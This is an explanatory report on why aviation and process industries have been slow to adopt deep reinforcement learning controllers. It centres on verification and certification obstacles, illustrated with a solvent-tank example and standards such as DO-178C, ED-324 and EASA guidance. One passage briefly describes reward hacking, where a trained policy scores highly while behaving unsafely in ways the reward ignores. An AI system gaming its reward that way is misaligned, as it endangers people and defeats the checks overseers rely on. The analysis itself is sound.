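# Why safety-critical industries have been slow to adopt deep reinforcement learning, and the verification obstacles behind it

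## How deep reinforcement learning differs from the controllers industry already certifies

Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) builds a controller by trial and error. A neural network, which is a long arithmetic formula with thousands of adjustable numbers, operates a machine or a simulation of it, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to raise a score for the results. The method has produced game-playing programs and controllers for racing drones, but aviation, process plants, nuclear power and rail have put few DRL controllers in charge of functions whose failure can kill people.

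Safety-critical industries have been slow to adopt deep reinforcement learning (DRL) largely because engineers have no general method for showing that a trained network will meet its safety requirements in all the conditions it can encounter, and certification depends on that kind of evidence. In addition, older controllers already do much of the work well, and a DRL controller takes a great deal of data, simulation and engineering to build.

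Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call the lack of rigorous guarantees a major barrier to deployment. Regulators have only recently turned to reinforcement learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) released a proposed concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August.

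### One tank, three controllers

Take a tank of flammable solvent. Liquid runs in at a rate that the upstream process determines and runs out through a valve at the bottom. The controller sets the valve anywhere from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open), and its job is to hold the level at 1 metre. The level must stay below 1.4 metres. If *A* is the floor area of the tank, *q* the inflow, *a* the valve position and *k* a constant for the valve, the level *h* changes according to

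*A* · d*h*/d*t* = *q* − *k* · *a* · √*h*

For illustration, let *A* be 1 square metre and *k* be 0.01 in metres and seconds. A fully open valve then passes 10 litres a second at the target level, so the valve must be half open to balance an inflow of 5 litres a second. Level control also accounts for much of the practical experience with reinforcement learning. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) found few trials of reinforcement learning on physical process equipment, and cascaded tanks were the most common test system.

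Most plants would use a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller here. It computes the error *e* = *h* − 1 and sets the valve to

*a* = *K*ₚ·*e* + *K*ᵢ·∫*e* d*t* + *K*_d·d*e*/d*t*

A PID controller's proportional term opens the valve in proportion to the present error, the integral term removes any persistent offset, and the derivative term reacts to how fast the level is moving. The controller consists of these three terms, and an engineer tunes one number for each. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) reports that PID controllers dominate the layer of plant automation that holds variables at their targets. However, the theory behind them assumes linear dynamics, and the formula doesn't include limits on the level, such as 1.4 metres, so engineers can respect them only indirectly, through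 tuning, as *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) explains.

Model predictive control (MPC) puts the limit in explicitly. At every step, say once a second, the controller measures the level, uses the tank equation to predict the next few minutes under different sequences of valve positions, and looks for the sequence that solves

minimise Σ [(*h*ₖ − 1)² + λ(*a*ₖ − *a*ₖ₋₁)²], subject to *h*ₖ ≤ 1.4 and 0 ≤ *a*ₖ ≤ 1 at each predicted step *k*

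where λ sets how much to discourage abrupt valve movements. It applies the first valve position only, then measures again and solves the problem afresh. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, count this built-in handling of limits, together with a strong theory of stability, among the chief advantages of MPC over reinforcement learning. The computation is the price. With a nonlinear model the solver's running time often has no upper bound, and the solver may return no usable answer at all. The guarantee also holds for the model and only as far as the model resembles the tank; an optimiser may even favour actions that exploit a model error, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out.

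A DRL controller does most of its computing in training, before it goes into service. Training produces the *policy*, the function that turns each observation of the *state* into an *action*. The state is the condition of the tank, here the level, how fast it is changing and the inflow. The action is the valve position. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, for example −(*h* − 1)², with a further 10 points off if the level passes 1.4 metres.

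In DRL the policy is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum *z* through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs *z* if it is positive and zero otherwise. A modest network for the tank, with three inputs, two layers of 64 ReLU units and one output, has 4,481 adjustable numbers. Depending on the state, each of its 128 ReLU units either passes on its sum or outputs zero, so the formula that links level to valve is made up of flat pieces. The number of possible pieces is the main reason that proof takes so much computation.

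### Training, and what it leaves behind

Training starts from random weights. The policy controls a simulated tank, with some randomness added to its actions to find better ones, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to a higher return more likely. The return is the sum of rewards *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where a discount γ just below 1 makes later rewards count slightly less. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate this return, and use its estimates to determine how to change the policy.

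All this takes an enormous number of trials, even for small problems, and Lawrence and colleagues note that engineers cannot probe a physical plant so extensively. They therefore train the controller in a simulator, and the difference between the simulator and the real machine is called the simulator gap. *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* (2023) trained a level controller for two stacked tanks in simulation and then turned to real tanks. The only difference was that the real tanks could overflow, and when the upper one did, part of the water fell into the lower. The simulator left out overflow, the event a safety engineer would care about most.

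One remedy is to train on many slightly different simulators. *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning* (2023) did this for a similar rig by varying the parameters of the tank model, then tested five policies, each trained from a different random seed, on the real tanks. Reiter and colleagues observe that this approach assumes the real system lies within the range of the training models. Varying the size of a drain hole, for example, does not add overflow to a model that leaves it out.

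A trained policy is quick and evaluates a formula of fixed size, so engineers can usually put a tight bound on its computing time, which they often cannot do for nonlinear MPC. The evidence on control quality is mixed. In the comparisons that Reiter and colleagues collected, MPC mostly did better where a good model existed, with costs lower by less than 4% in two studies and by 16% in another. Reinforcement learning did better in real flights of racing drones and in some cases with poor models, though the MPC in those cases lacked the robust techniques designed to handle poor models. On a plain tank like the one here, *Integrating process design and control using reinforcement learning* (2021) found that a controller with proportional and derivative terms moved the valve more erratically than a trained policy did. DRL is not needed to hold a tank's level, however. It is more attractive for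 machines that are hard to model or too fast for online optimisation, which also tend to be harder to verify.

How a policy can be assessed depends on whether its training stops before use. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" systems, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. An assessor can examine a frozen policy like any other fixed piece of software, and must examine it again after each update. A policy that keeps learning has no fixed version to examine, so assurance has to cover the learning process itself, and the FAA treats that assurance as a matter for research.

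Freezing a DRL policy also has a drawback, because the policy may need fresh data and retraining if the plant changes its target, its pump or its operating range. Retraining produces 4,481 new parameters instead of three retuned ones.

### The chain an assessor expects

*Verification* means showing that a system meets its written requirements. *Validation* means showing that those requirements, and the system built to them, suit the real use. A tank controller could pass verification against a level limit of 1.4 metres but fail validation because the tank has an overflow pipe at 1.2 metres. *Certification* is formal acceptance by an authority or accredited body that a system meets the safety rules for its use.

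The amount of evidence required for certification depends on the *assurance level*, a grade based on the harm a failure could cause. Aviation has five design assurance levels (DALs), which correspond to failures ranging from catastrophic to no safety effect. Process and machinery industries use safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4. Higher levels require more redundancy, more rigorous testing and stricter limits on design, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). A tank of water on a laboratory bench may need no grade, but the same tank would need one if it held solvent and stood beside an occupied control room.

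Whatever the level, the evidence forms a chain. For the tank, it starts with the hazard that solvent overflows and catches fire. The designer turns this hazard into a system requirement that the solvent level must never pass 1.4 metres while the inflow is at most 10 litres a second. Engineers call such a precise statement of what must never happen a safety property. The designer then derives a requirement on the controller that the valve must be fully open at 1.3 metres or above, unless the solvent level is already falling. Anyone can check the reasoning, because a fully open valve at 1.3 metres passes about 11.4 litres a second, which is more than the maximum inflow (leaving aside the time the valve takes to move).

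Arithmetic shows that the PID design meets this requirement. With a proportional gain of 4, an error of 0.3 metres contributes 1.2, which is already beyond fully open, so the requirement holds as long as the code stops the integral term from going below zero. A test then raises the level to 1.3 metres and checks the valve. According to *RBT4DNN* (2025), the rules for critical systems such as aircraft and medical devices require each test to trace back to a requirement in this way. Aviation also measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code.

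### Where a trained policy breaks it

The reward is the nearest thing to a specification that the training algorithm receives. The reward above subtracts 10 for passing 1.4 metres, but with no discounting, a policy can make up that loss over 1,000 seconds of tracking with a squared error smaller by 0.01. The policy with the highest score may therefore allow occasional overflows. Raising the penalty makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Constrained forms of reinforcement learning handle violations separately from the reward, but they usually limit them only on average, which Bloor and colleagues judge insufficient for most engineering systems.

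In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) worked through a full example with a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching its goal before its energy ran out, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and have at most a 0.1 probability of hitting an obstacle. The reward increased with progress towards the goal and fell by 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and by 10 for a collision. It had no energy term and did not include the 20-step limit or either probability threshold.

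The trained policy passed the developers' 1,000 trials. A separate verification team, using a plan the developers had not seen, then ran 250 trials starting close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps, so the policy failed two of its three requirements. With 250 trials, the shortfall in success rate could be due to chance. But the earlier pass is no more conclusive, because an average of about 16 steps in unsafe zones does not show that every mission stayed under 20.

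Imrie and colleagues also warn of reward hacking, where the highest-scoring policy behaves badly in a way the reward doesn't account for. Their vehicle might learn to drive to its goal in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load.

The weights are a separate difficulty. A reviewer can identify the number in the PID design that opens the valve at 1.3 metres, but nobody can do this in a network of 4,481 numbers. The designer of a learned system cannot derive low-level requirements and justify them against higher ones, and in the FAA's words "those links are broken". Conventional methods still work for the chip and the code that run the network. They can establish that the weights in service are the ones training produced, but not that those weights are good.

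An engineer can still try to prove the requirement about 1.3 metres for the network as a whole, without explaining any single weight, because the requirement concerns inputs and outputs. It is also easy to write down because there are only three inputs. *RBT4DNN* describes the difficulty of formalising requirements for components that take in camera images. The FAA expects that new assurance methods, possibly including formal methods (mathematical proof), will have to replace the lost traceability.

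A DRL policy can also take a plant into states that its existing records don't cover. For example, ten years of records from a PID loop that kept the tank level between 0.95 and 1.05 metres would have no data at 1.2 metres, which a DRL policy would regularly reach if it let the level swing to smooth the outflow. A new PID loop would also change the states that the tank passes through, but engineers can analyse it from its formula, while the evidence for a learned component usually rests on datasets that represent its use. Reiter and colleagues report that once outside the range of their training, policies behave in ways that hardly anyone can predict. Imrie and colleagues found that their assurance method's step for producing fixed training and verification datasets did not carry over to reinforcement learning. They replaced it with plans for how to generate experience, test the policy and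 look for its failures.

The same feedback lets small errors add up. With an inflow of 5 litres a second, the valve should be set to 0.5. A policy that sets it to 0.42 raises the level by less than a millimetre in the first second, and an assessor looking only at that decision might well accept it. If the policy keeps the valve there, the level climbs to about 1.42 metres. Marzari and colleagues point out that, in general, a policy can be robust at every step and still violate safety over a long run. Verification therefore has to cover the closed loop, meaning the policy and the tank together, because each action changes what the policy observes next.

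## What surveys, reviews and practitioners say is holding adoption back

Most of the 62 studies reviewed in *Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning in Process Industries* (Paz Ramos and Busboom, 2025) went no further than simulation. The studies came from two databases of engineering research and covered products from steel to ice cream, and about half dealt with process control. A year earlier, a group at Shell wrote in *Real-time Optimization of Industrial Processes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Stolte and colleagues, 2024) that the method's use in complex industrial processes was "yet to be widely explored". Their own contribution was a proof of concept for a catalytic reactor.

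A search of journals misses controllers that companies use but don't write about. Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020) report in *Industry engagement with control research* that some successful products contain advanced control methods that firms never publicised, because they wanted confidentiality or had no incentive to write them up. The number of DRL installations is therefore probably higher than the literature suggests, by an unknown margin.

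### What control engineers rate highly

Samad and colleagues belong to the Industry Committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), a worldwide federation of control engineering bodies. In March 2018 the committee asked its 77 members to rate the practical impact of 16 technologies, and 66 replied. IFAC (2019) published the results along with the members' forecasts for five years ahead. Six of the 16 are most relevant here:

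| Technology | High impact in 2018 | Low or no impact in 2018 | High impact expected in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 0% | 78% |
| Model predictive control | 62% | 11% | 85% |
| Robust control | 26% | 35% | 42% |
| Intelligent control | 24% | 38% | 59% |
| Nonlinear control | 21% | 44% | 42% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 38% | 44% |

The survey did not list reinforcement learning. The nearest entry was intelligent control, a label engineers commonly use for neural networks and fuzzy logic. The survey therefore cannot measure how slowly DRL has spread, but it gives some idea of the methods DRL competes with.

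The low score for robust control suggests that a mathematical guarantee is not enough to get a control method adopted, and that verification is not the only obstacle. Robust control design methods come with a proof that the loop stays stable as long as the real machine differs from the model by no more than a stated amount. Yet only about a quarter of the members thought robust control had had a high impact.

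These figures are the opinions of committee members, 34 of whom had a background in the process industries, 14 in aerospace and 10 in the car industry. Opinions can lag behind practice. Plants and other users already had several thousand MPC applications by 2003, yet only 59% of the process-industry members rated its impact as high, and Samad and colleagues suspect that many members hadn't heard of the successes. An earlier questionnaire, IFAC's *Survey-Apr2015* (2015), went to the pilot version of the committee. In a blog post about the published results, Thapliyal reports that there were 23 respondents and that PID came first and MPC second. In the full 2018 list, PID was again first, but MPC was fourth, behind two techniques for building models and estimating states from measurements.

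### Cost, simulators and skills

Honeywell's control system for ethylene plants is an example of what DRL has to beat. It runs 15 to 30 predictive controllers, each of which recalculates every 30 to 60 seconds, under an optimiser that sets targets for the whole site. According to Samad and colleagues, the system typically raises production by $1.5 million to $3 million a year and saves energy. Installation takes 9 to 12 months, after which the plant needs half of one engineer's time or a quarterly visit from Honeywell. A DRL controller that did slightly better would have to recover its development cost from the difference. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) says of robotics, transport and supply chains that the method has to outperform optimal control and operations research, probably by a wide margin, before many people will switch.

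Better control may also not be buyers' top priority. Two working groups of the IFAC committee asked people in industry to rank twelve reasons for improving their next generation of products and processes. The 31 respondents from the process industries ranked cost reduction first, quality second, and availability and reliability third. The five from aerospace also ranked cost first, but five people are too few to represent an industry. Researchers usually report how closely a controller tracks its target. This is a measure of performance, which was not among the process industries' top three reasons.

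A talk to chemical engineers, *A practitioner's assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications* (2023), judged DRL against five requirements for an industrial controller: intelligent, consistent, offset-free, nominally stable and flexible. "Offset-free" means that the controller brings the process back exactly to its target after a lasting disturbance. Suppose dirt narrows the valve on the solvent tank, so less liquid passes at every valve position. The integral term of a PID controller keeps opening the valve until the level is back at 1 metre. The policy described earlier receives only the level, its rate of change and the inflow, so it may let the level settle at 1.05 metres. Engineers can fix this by giving the policy the accumulated error as a fourth input, but PID has this feature built in. *A Practitioner's Assessment* concludes that DRL is unlikely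 to replace PID or MPC, but may help to tune controllers, advise operators during upsets and manage plant-wide disturbances such as changes in the weather.

Other difficulties arise before a policy is ready to verify. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) draws on a real deployment at a research factory, where many of the problems came from setting up the learning task. The policy could observe only part of the state, the team had to choose suitable actions and weight the terms of the reward, some rewards arrived late, and training depended on a simulator. Learning on the live system looked feasible but would have required safe ways to explore and far fewer trials. The study cites earlier work on both needs, including a 2021 paper by Gabriel Dulac-Arnold and colleagues on the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning. The study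 covers only one testbed, and according to the paper, plants that have to make money would probably face further organisational and economic obstacles.

Simulators are harder to obtain in some industries than in others. Samad and colleagues explain that designers of flight controls can start from the equations of motion, whereas most process plants have to build their models from operating data. Each reactor also gets its own controller. Reusing a trained policy could spread the cost, but Paz Ramos and Busboom found that researchers in semiconductor manufacturing rarely demonstrate transferring one between machines or product lines. The shortage of good simulators therefore helps explain why refineries have held back, but is a weaker explanation for aircraft.

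A lack of skills may also be slowing adoption. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* describes the learning curve as much steeper than for deep learning. Most engineering students don't specialise in control and may take only one course in it. When the IFAC committee consulted 43 academics and industrial engineers about that course, both groups counted PID among the core topics. But MPC spread even though few plant engineers were experts in it. The several thousand applications in 2003 used just five commercial products, and customers need less expertise of their own when a vendor sells a method as a package with support.

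*What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?*, an article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, also lists high initial investment, integration with old equipment and organisational resistance as obstacles. It covers autonomous control of every kind, not only deep reinforcement learning. The article cites a survey by Schneider Electric, an automation supplier, in which 44% of senior executives in energy and chemicals said autonomous operation would be a critical priority for their organisations. The survey is evidence of interest, but it comes from a company that hopes to sell to these executives, and it doesn't show how many of them would accept a trained policy.

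The evidence on liability is thinner. Samad and colleagues describe how, in many industries, one company writes the requirements, another designs the controller and a third tests it. A trained policy also depends on a simulator and a reward function. If the solvent tank overflowed, the plant, the vendor and whoever built the simulator could each blame one of the others. A buyer might well hesitate for that reason, but this is an inference from how the industries work, and there are no figures to support it.

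### What reviews of certification found

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 229 papers, selected from 13,464 search results covering 2015 to September 2020. The main concern was that most existing standards do not fit machine learning, because engineers write the rules of conventional software into its code, while a learned system gets its rules from data and training. At the time, no standard dealt specifically with certifying machine learning. The review also found that researchers relied on a narrow range of datasets and models and had too little contact with industry.

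The review's search terms combined machine learning with safety and certification, mainly in transport, and the team excluded papers that improved performance without any safety guarantee. Readers can therefore use it to compare certification problems with each other, but not to find out whether price or skills matter more. Thales Canada, Bell Textron Canada, CAE and Bombardier were industrial partners in the project that funded the review, which suggests that these aerospace companies see certification as more than a formality.

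The same Franco-Canadian research programme produced *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), in which a working group from aviation, the car industry and rail identified seven main challenges: verifiability, probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability, data quality and representativeness, explainability, and robustness. Most of these concern evidence in some form, so an engineer could reasonably count them as "verification" in the broad sense, while a specialist in mathematical proof would count only one or two. Wang and Chung (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Safety-critical Systems*, reviewed 92 articles and pointed out that conventional testing and model checking assume a system that does not change, an objection that does not apply to a frozen policy.

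Practitioners' own views are harder to find. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) used a web questionnaire to survey engineers and managers working on safety-critical systems, recruited partly through LinkedIn groups. They rated challenges already named in the academic literature, such as the enormous number of possible inputs, the opacity of the models and the difficulty of specifying what a learned component should do. All the categories concerned the verification and validation of machine learning, so the survey could only show which of these problems respondents considered worst, not whether other obstacles mattered more.

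The 2025 National Academies report covers machine learning as a whole up to the end of 2024, and most of its examples involve recognising images. A committee took briefings from researchers, automation experts and safety professionals, then agreed on the findings. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded the study. Of the ten committee members who completed it, eight worked at universities and the other two at IBM and Microsoft, so aircraft makers, plant operators and regulators contributed only from outside the committee.

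The main finding of the National Academies report is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures. It found little contact between the two groups and considerable scepticism among the safety engineers. It also found that existing methods often fail to recognise when an input lies outside the range of the training data, and that learned components rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. The last point bears directly on DRL, since a tank policy that scores highly may still allow occasional overflows.

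In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, committee chair George Pappas says that machine-learning researchers may be content with 95% or 97% accuracy, while safety-critical systems call for error rates of 10⁻⁹. The comparison does not transfer neatly to a controller, because the first figure is typically the share of images labelled correctly and the second is a rate of failures. A valve position has no correct label to match, and 0.49 will usually work as well as 0.50. The report also accepts that a system can meet its target with components that fall short of it, if the designers add safeguards.

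Aerospace engineers were still listing similar obstacles in late 2026. In *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development*, Neophytides (2026) and Ignacio Vidal Franco of Boeing in Spain argue that even AI-based systems that perform well technically need traceability, measures of uncertainty, human oversight and a deterministic fallback before operational use.

### How much weight the testimony can bear

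Verification researchers often state as fact that the lack of guarantees keeps reinforcement learning out of dangerous work. Marzari and colleagues do so in the opening lines of their survey, without citing any study of adoption. They also develop verification methods, which gives them a reason to consider the problem important. They may well be right, but the claim is an assumption that motivates their paper, and it does little to explain why a particular refinery turned down a project. Control engineers and vendors also have an interest in selling the methods they know.

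Surveys can show what people believe is stopping them, but they are much worse at separating causes, because the causes overlap. Suppose a DRL policy would save a plant $50,000 a year and cost $100,000 to develop, so that it pays for itself in two years. If the safety evidence costs another $400,000, the payback time becomes ten years and the manager rejects the project. The manager will probably give "cost" as the reason, although verification made up four-fifths of it. It is just as easy to overstate the role of verification. A company that drops DRL at the pilot stage because MPC works well enough never reaches a safety assessor, so it never finds out whether verification would have stopped it.

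If verification were the only obstacle, reinforcement learning should be routine wherever a bad decision only wastes money. One of the studies that Paz Ramos and Busboom reviewed applied it to purchasing, production and distribution at an ice cream manufacturer, but that study too ran in a simulation. This kind of planning doesn't require safety certification, so data, cost or lack of benefit must account for some of the delay.

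The history of MPC, however, suggests that certification can slow the adoption of even a well-understood controller. MPC runs in refineries, petrochemical plants and paper mills, while commercial airliners still fly with PID loops whose settings change with flight conditions. Samad and colleagues attribute this at least partly to certification and the verification and validation it requires, which can take longer than designing the controller. Other differences may also contribute, since engineers can treat most refinery processes as linear but cannot do so in flight, and a plant can have a control engineer on site to adjust the controller after installation. Still, aviation has been slow to use MPC for flight control even though it contains no neural network and has a well-developed theory of stability. A DRL controller faces the same certification process without the traceable design that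 MPC can offer.

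## What aviation's certification documents accept

For software on board an aircraft, certification mostly means following DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. The FAA and EASA recognise it as one acceptable way to show that software meets the regulations. A manufacturer can propose another way, but must persuade the authority that it is as good.

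### From failure severity to lines of code

DO-178C applies aviation's five assurance levels to software, as levels A to E. At the higher levels, it requires evidence that includes structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests execute.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, usually with deaths | Every statement, both outcomes of every decision, and proof that each condition in a decision matters on its own |
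| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | Every statement |
| D | Minor: some extra work for the crew | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None, and no other DO-178C objectives |

Aviation aims for each catastrophic hazard to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. For software, DO-178C relies on a disciplined development process rather than assigning a failure rate.

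Traceability is a large part of that discipline from level C upwards. Engineers break each system requirement down into high-level software requirements and then into low-level ones detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. They must be able to trace every requirement to code and every piece of code back to a requirement, so that they can catch functions that are missing and functions nobody asked for.

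Suppose the controller for the solvent tank were airborne software. The code for its 1.3-metre requirement has a single decision with two conditions. If the level is at least 1.3 metres and is not falling, the code opens the valve fully; otherwise it uses the PID formula. Two tests are enough for level B, such as one at 1.35 metres and one at 1.2 metres, both with the level rising. Level A requires a third test, at 1.35 metres with the level falling, to show that the second condition can change the outcome by itself. If the programmer had mistyped that condition so that it was always true, the first two tests would pass and the third would fail.

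Engineers write these tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests reach. Unreached code means a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose. Coverage is therefore a check on the tests and the requirements, and it works because a conventional program implements different behaviours in different lines of code.

### Three tests for 4,481 numbers

A neural network's weights encode its behaviour. The code for the tank policy would fit on one page. A loop computes each unit's sum and outputs either that sum or zero, and a last step limits the result to between 0 and 1.

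The same few lines of code run for all 128 ReLU units. In almost any test, some units have positive sums and others negative ones, so one test covers both outcomes of that decision. Covering the code that limits the valve position takes two more tests, one where the network's raw output is below 0 and one where it is above 1. Three tests therefore achieve full structural coverage, even by the level A measure. If the programmer writes the ReLU as "the larger of *z* and zero", the ReLU code has no branch to cover.

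Those three tests sample very little of what the policy can do. Each unit in the first layer switches on or off at a plane in the three-dimensional input space, and 64 planes can divide that space into up to 43,745 regions. The second layer can divide each region further. A different formula links the level to the valve in every region, and any of these formulas could hold the valve half shut at 1.35 metres. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would also change neither the code nor the coverage it needs.

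DO-178C has rules for data that govern a program's behaviour, such as a table of engine limits. The applicant must show that each value is correct. An engineer can check a turbine's maximum speed against the engine's specification, but no specification gives the correct value for an individual weight in a neural network.

### What the industry and NASA found missing

In 2021, SAE International's *SAE AIR6988*, published jointly with EUROCAE as ER-022, documented where existing aerospace standards for software, hardware and systems don't fit the way developers build machine-learning components, and outlined what a new standard would need. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gives three reasons for the poor fit: machine learning starts from data instead of requirements, people cannot directly understand the design of a complex model, and nobody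 can trace that design to the functions it serves.

Werner (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*. Werner also considers DO-200B, the standard for processing aeronautical data, insufficient, though it might seem a better fit for something built from data.

Deep reinforcement learning makes outputs even harder to trace, because its training data depend on the reward, the simulator and the policy's earlier mistakes. An auditor tracing a valve position back to its origin would have to examine all three.

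The most complete list of what could fill the gap comes from work at NASA. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) define evidence as a record from development plus a checkable statement about it. For the tank, that might be a test log plus the statement that the level stayed below 1.4 metres in all 1,000 runs. Their list covers the requirements, the intended operating conditions, the data, the choice of model and training algorithm, the measured performance and the integration into the aircraft, and each stage needs its own verification.

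The applicant has to measure performance during training, when training ends, and after converting the model into the form that will run on board. The last measurement matters because a developer might round the weights to fit a small processor, and the rounding could change the valve position near a limit. Agogino and colleagues also keep coverage on the list, but redefine it as how well the data and the model's range of inputs cover the requirements. By that measure, a thousand tests with the tank at around 1 metre add little, and a reviewer would want many with the level rising between 1.3 and 1.4 metres.

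All this applies to fixed networks trained by supervised learning, in which the training examples come with correct answers. The NASA report does not cover reinforcement learning. It also does not specify how much evidence is enough for a component of a given criticality, so an applicant could assemble every item on the list and still not know whether the FAA would approve the result.

### ED-324/ARP6983 and its limits

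The committee behind AIR6988 has been writing the missing standard, which will be numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its members come from manufacturers, authorities and universities, and its two chairs work at Airbus and Thales, respectively. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE presented a narrow scope for issue 1, based on the seventh draft. It covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and ground systems for air traffic, but only non-adaptive models trained by supervised learning, in software up to level C or its equivalent on the ground.

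A frozen DRL policy meets the first condition but not the second. It would also fail the third if it controlled anything whose failure could bring down the aircraft. The level limit applies to every kind of network. Engineers must still assess the hazards of each function, and they cannot use the document for functions assigned level A or B. The committee says it set this limit out of caution because the technology is new.

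Excluding reinforcement learning also has a technical basis. The August 2025 slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This description suits a network that detects runways, because an engineer can compare each answer with the correct one and count the errors. The tank policy fits it less well, because valve positions have no correct labels and small errors can add up.

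A developer might try to get around the restriction by training a DRL policy, recording its valve positions in a million different states, and then training a second network to reproduce them. The second network is formally a product of supervised learning, but its "correct" answers come from a policy that nobody has verified, so a perfect copy would overflow the tank wherever the original did. An authority would have good reason to examine the original policy rather than rely on the copy's formal classification.

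Supervised learning may also have come first simply because aviation had more need for it than for DRL. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) lists perception in poor visibility and flight path prediction as tasks that draw aviation to machine learning because conventional engineering struggles with them. Developers can tackle both with labelled examples. Flight control, where DRL would be most useful, already has conventional methods that work.

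The standard is still a draft as of December 2026. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The committee has left reinforcement learning to issue 2 of the standard, and the page lists a preparatory report on reinforcement learning that analyzes gaps against ED-324, with a target date of 30 June 2027.

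That report sounds much like AIR6988, which came out in April 2021, at least five years and eight months before the standard it called for. At the same pace, a standard for reinforcement learning would appear in early 2033, though it should come sooner because issue 2 can build on issue 1. But a manufacturer starting work on a DRL flight controller today could not plan around a publication date.

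### EASA's route to reinforcement learning

EASA has moved faster than the standards committee, though mainly in draft guidance. Its documents sort AI systems into levels by the role people play, and these levels are unrelated to software levels A to E. At Level 1 the system helps a person perceive or decide. At Level 2 it can act automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it acts with little or no human intervention in real time. A DRL policy that moves a control surface by itself would be Level 2 or 3.

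| Date | EASA document | Scope | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | First concept paper | Supervised learning, Level 1 | Superseded |
| March 2024 | Concept Paper Issue 02 | Supervised and unsupervised learning, Levels 1 and 2 | Guidance |
| November 2025 | NPA 2025-07 | Supervised and unsupervised learning, Levels 1 and 2 | Proposed rules |
| June 2026 | Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | Draft guidance |

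EASA's 2021 paper set baseline requirements for systems that assist people, and Aviation Today's *EASA awaits industry feedback* (2021) described it as a preview of what engineers could expect. Issue 02 then developed the paper's central idea, *learning assurance*, which means planned evidence that the developers trained and checked a learned component properly. The evidence follows a W-shaped process. This extends the conventional V-shaped process, in which requirements go down one side and verification comes up the other, by adding phases for training the model and verifying what it has learned.

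According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, these objectives require the applicant to verify the model against a formal specification. The applicant must also show that the model behaves stably across its whole operational design domain, the declared range of conditions for which it is built. That includes edge cases, where one condition takes a rare value, and corner cases, where several do at once. Finally, the applicant must supply a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model can perform on new inputs than it did in assessment.

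The simplest bound comes from a fresh test set. Suppose a network detects runways and an engineer tests it on *n* images chosen at random from the conditions it will meet in service. With probability 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ error rate in the test + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

For 10,000 images and δ = 0.01 the last term is 0.015, so the engineer can be 99% confident that the true error rate is at most 1.5 percentage points above the measured one. The formula assumes that the images are independent and drawn from the same mix of conditions the system will meet in service.

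The tank policy breaks both assumptions if the engineer counts single decisions. The level at one second is nearly the same as the level a second earlier, and the policy's own actions determine which levels occur. After retraining, the old test set may contain states that the new policy never visits. The engineer can restore independence by counting whole runs, each with a random starting level and inflow pattern. Ten thousand simulated runs then give the same margin of 1.5 points on the share of runs that overflow. But this bound applies to the real tank only if the simulator reproduces the tank behavior that affects overflow. Learning assurance for DRL therefore depends on evidence about the simulator, just as it depends on evidence about the images for a runway detector.

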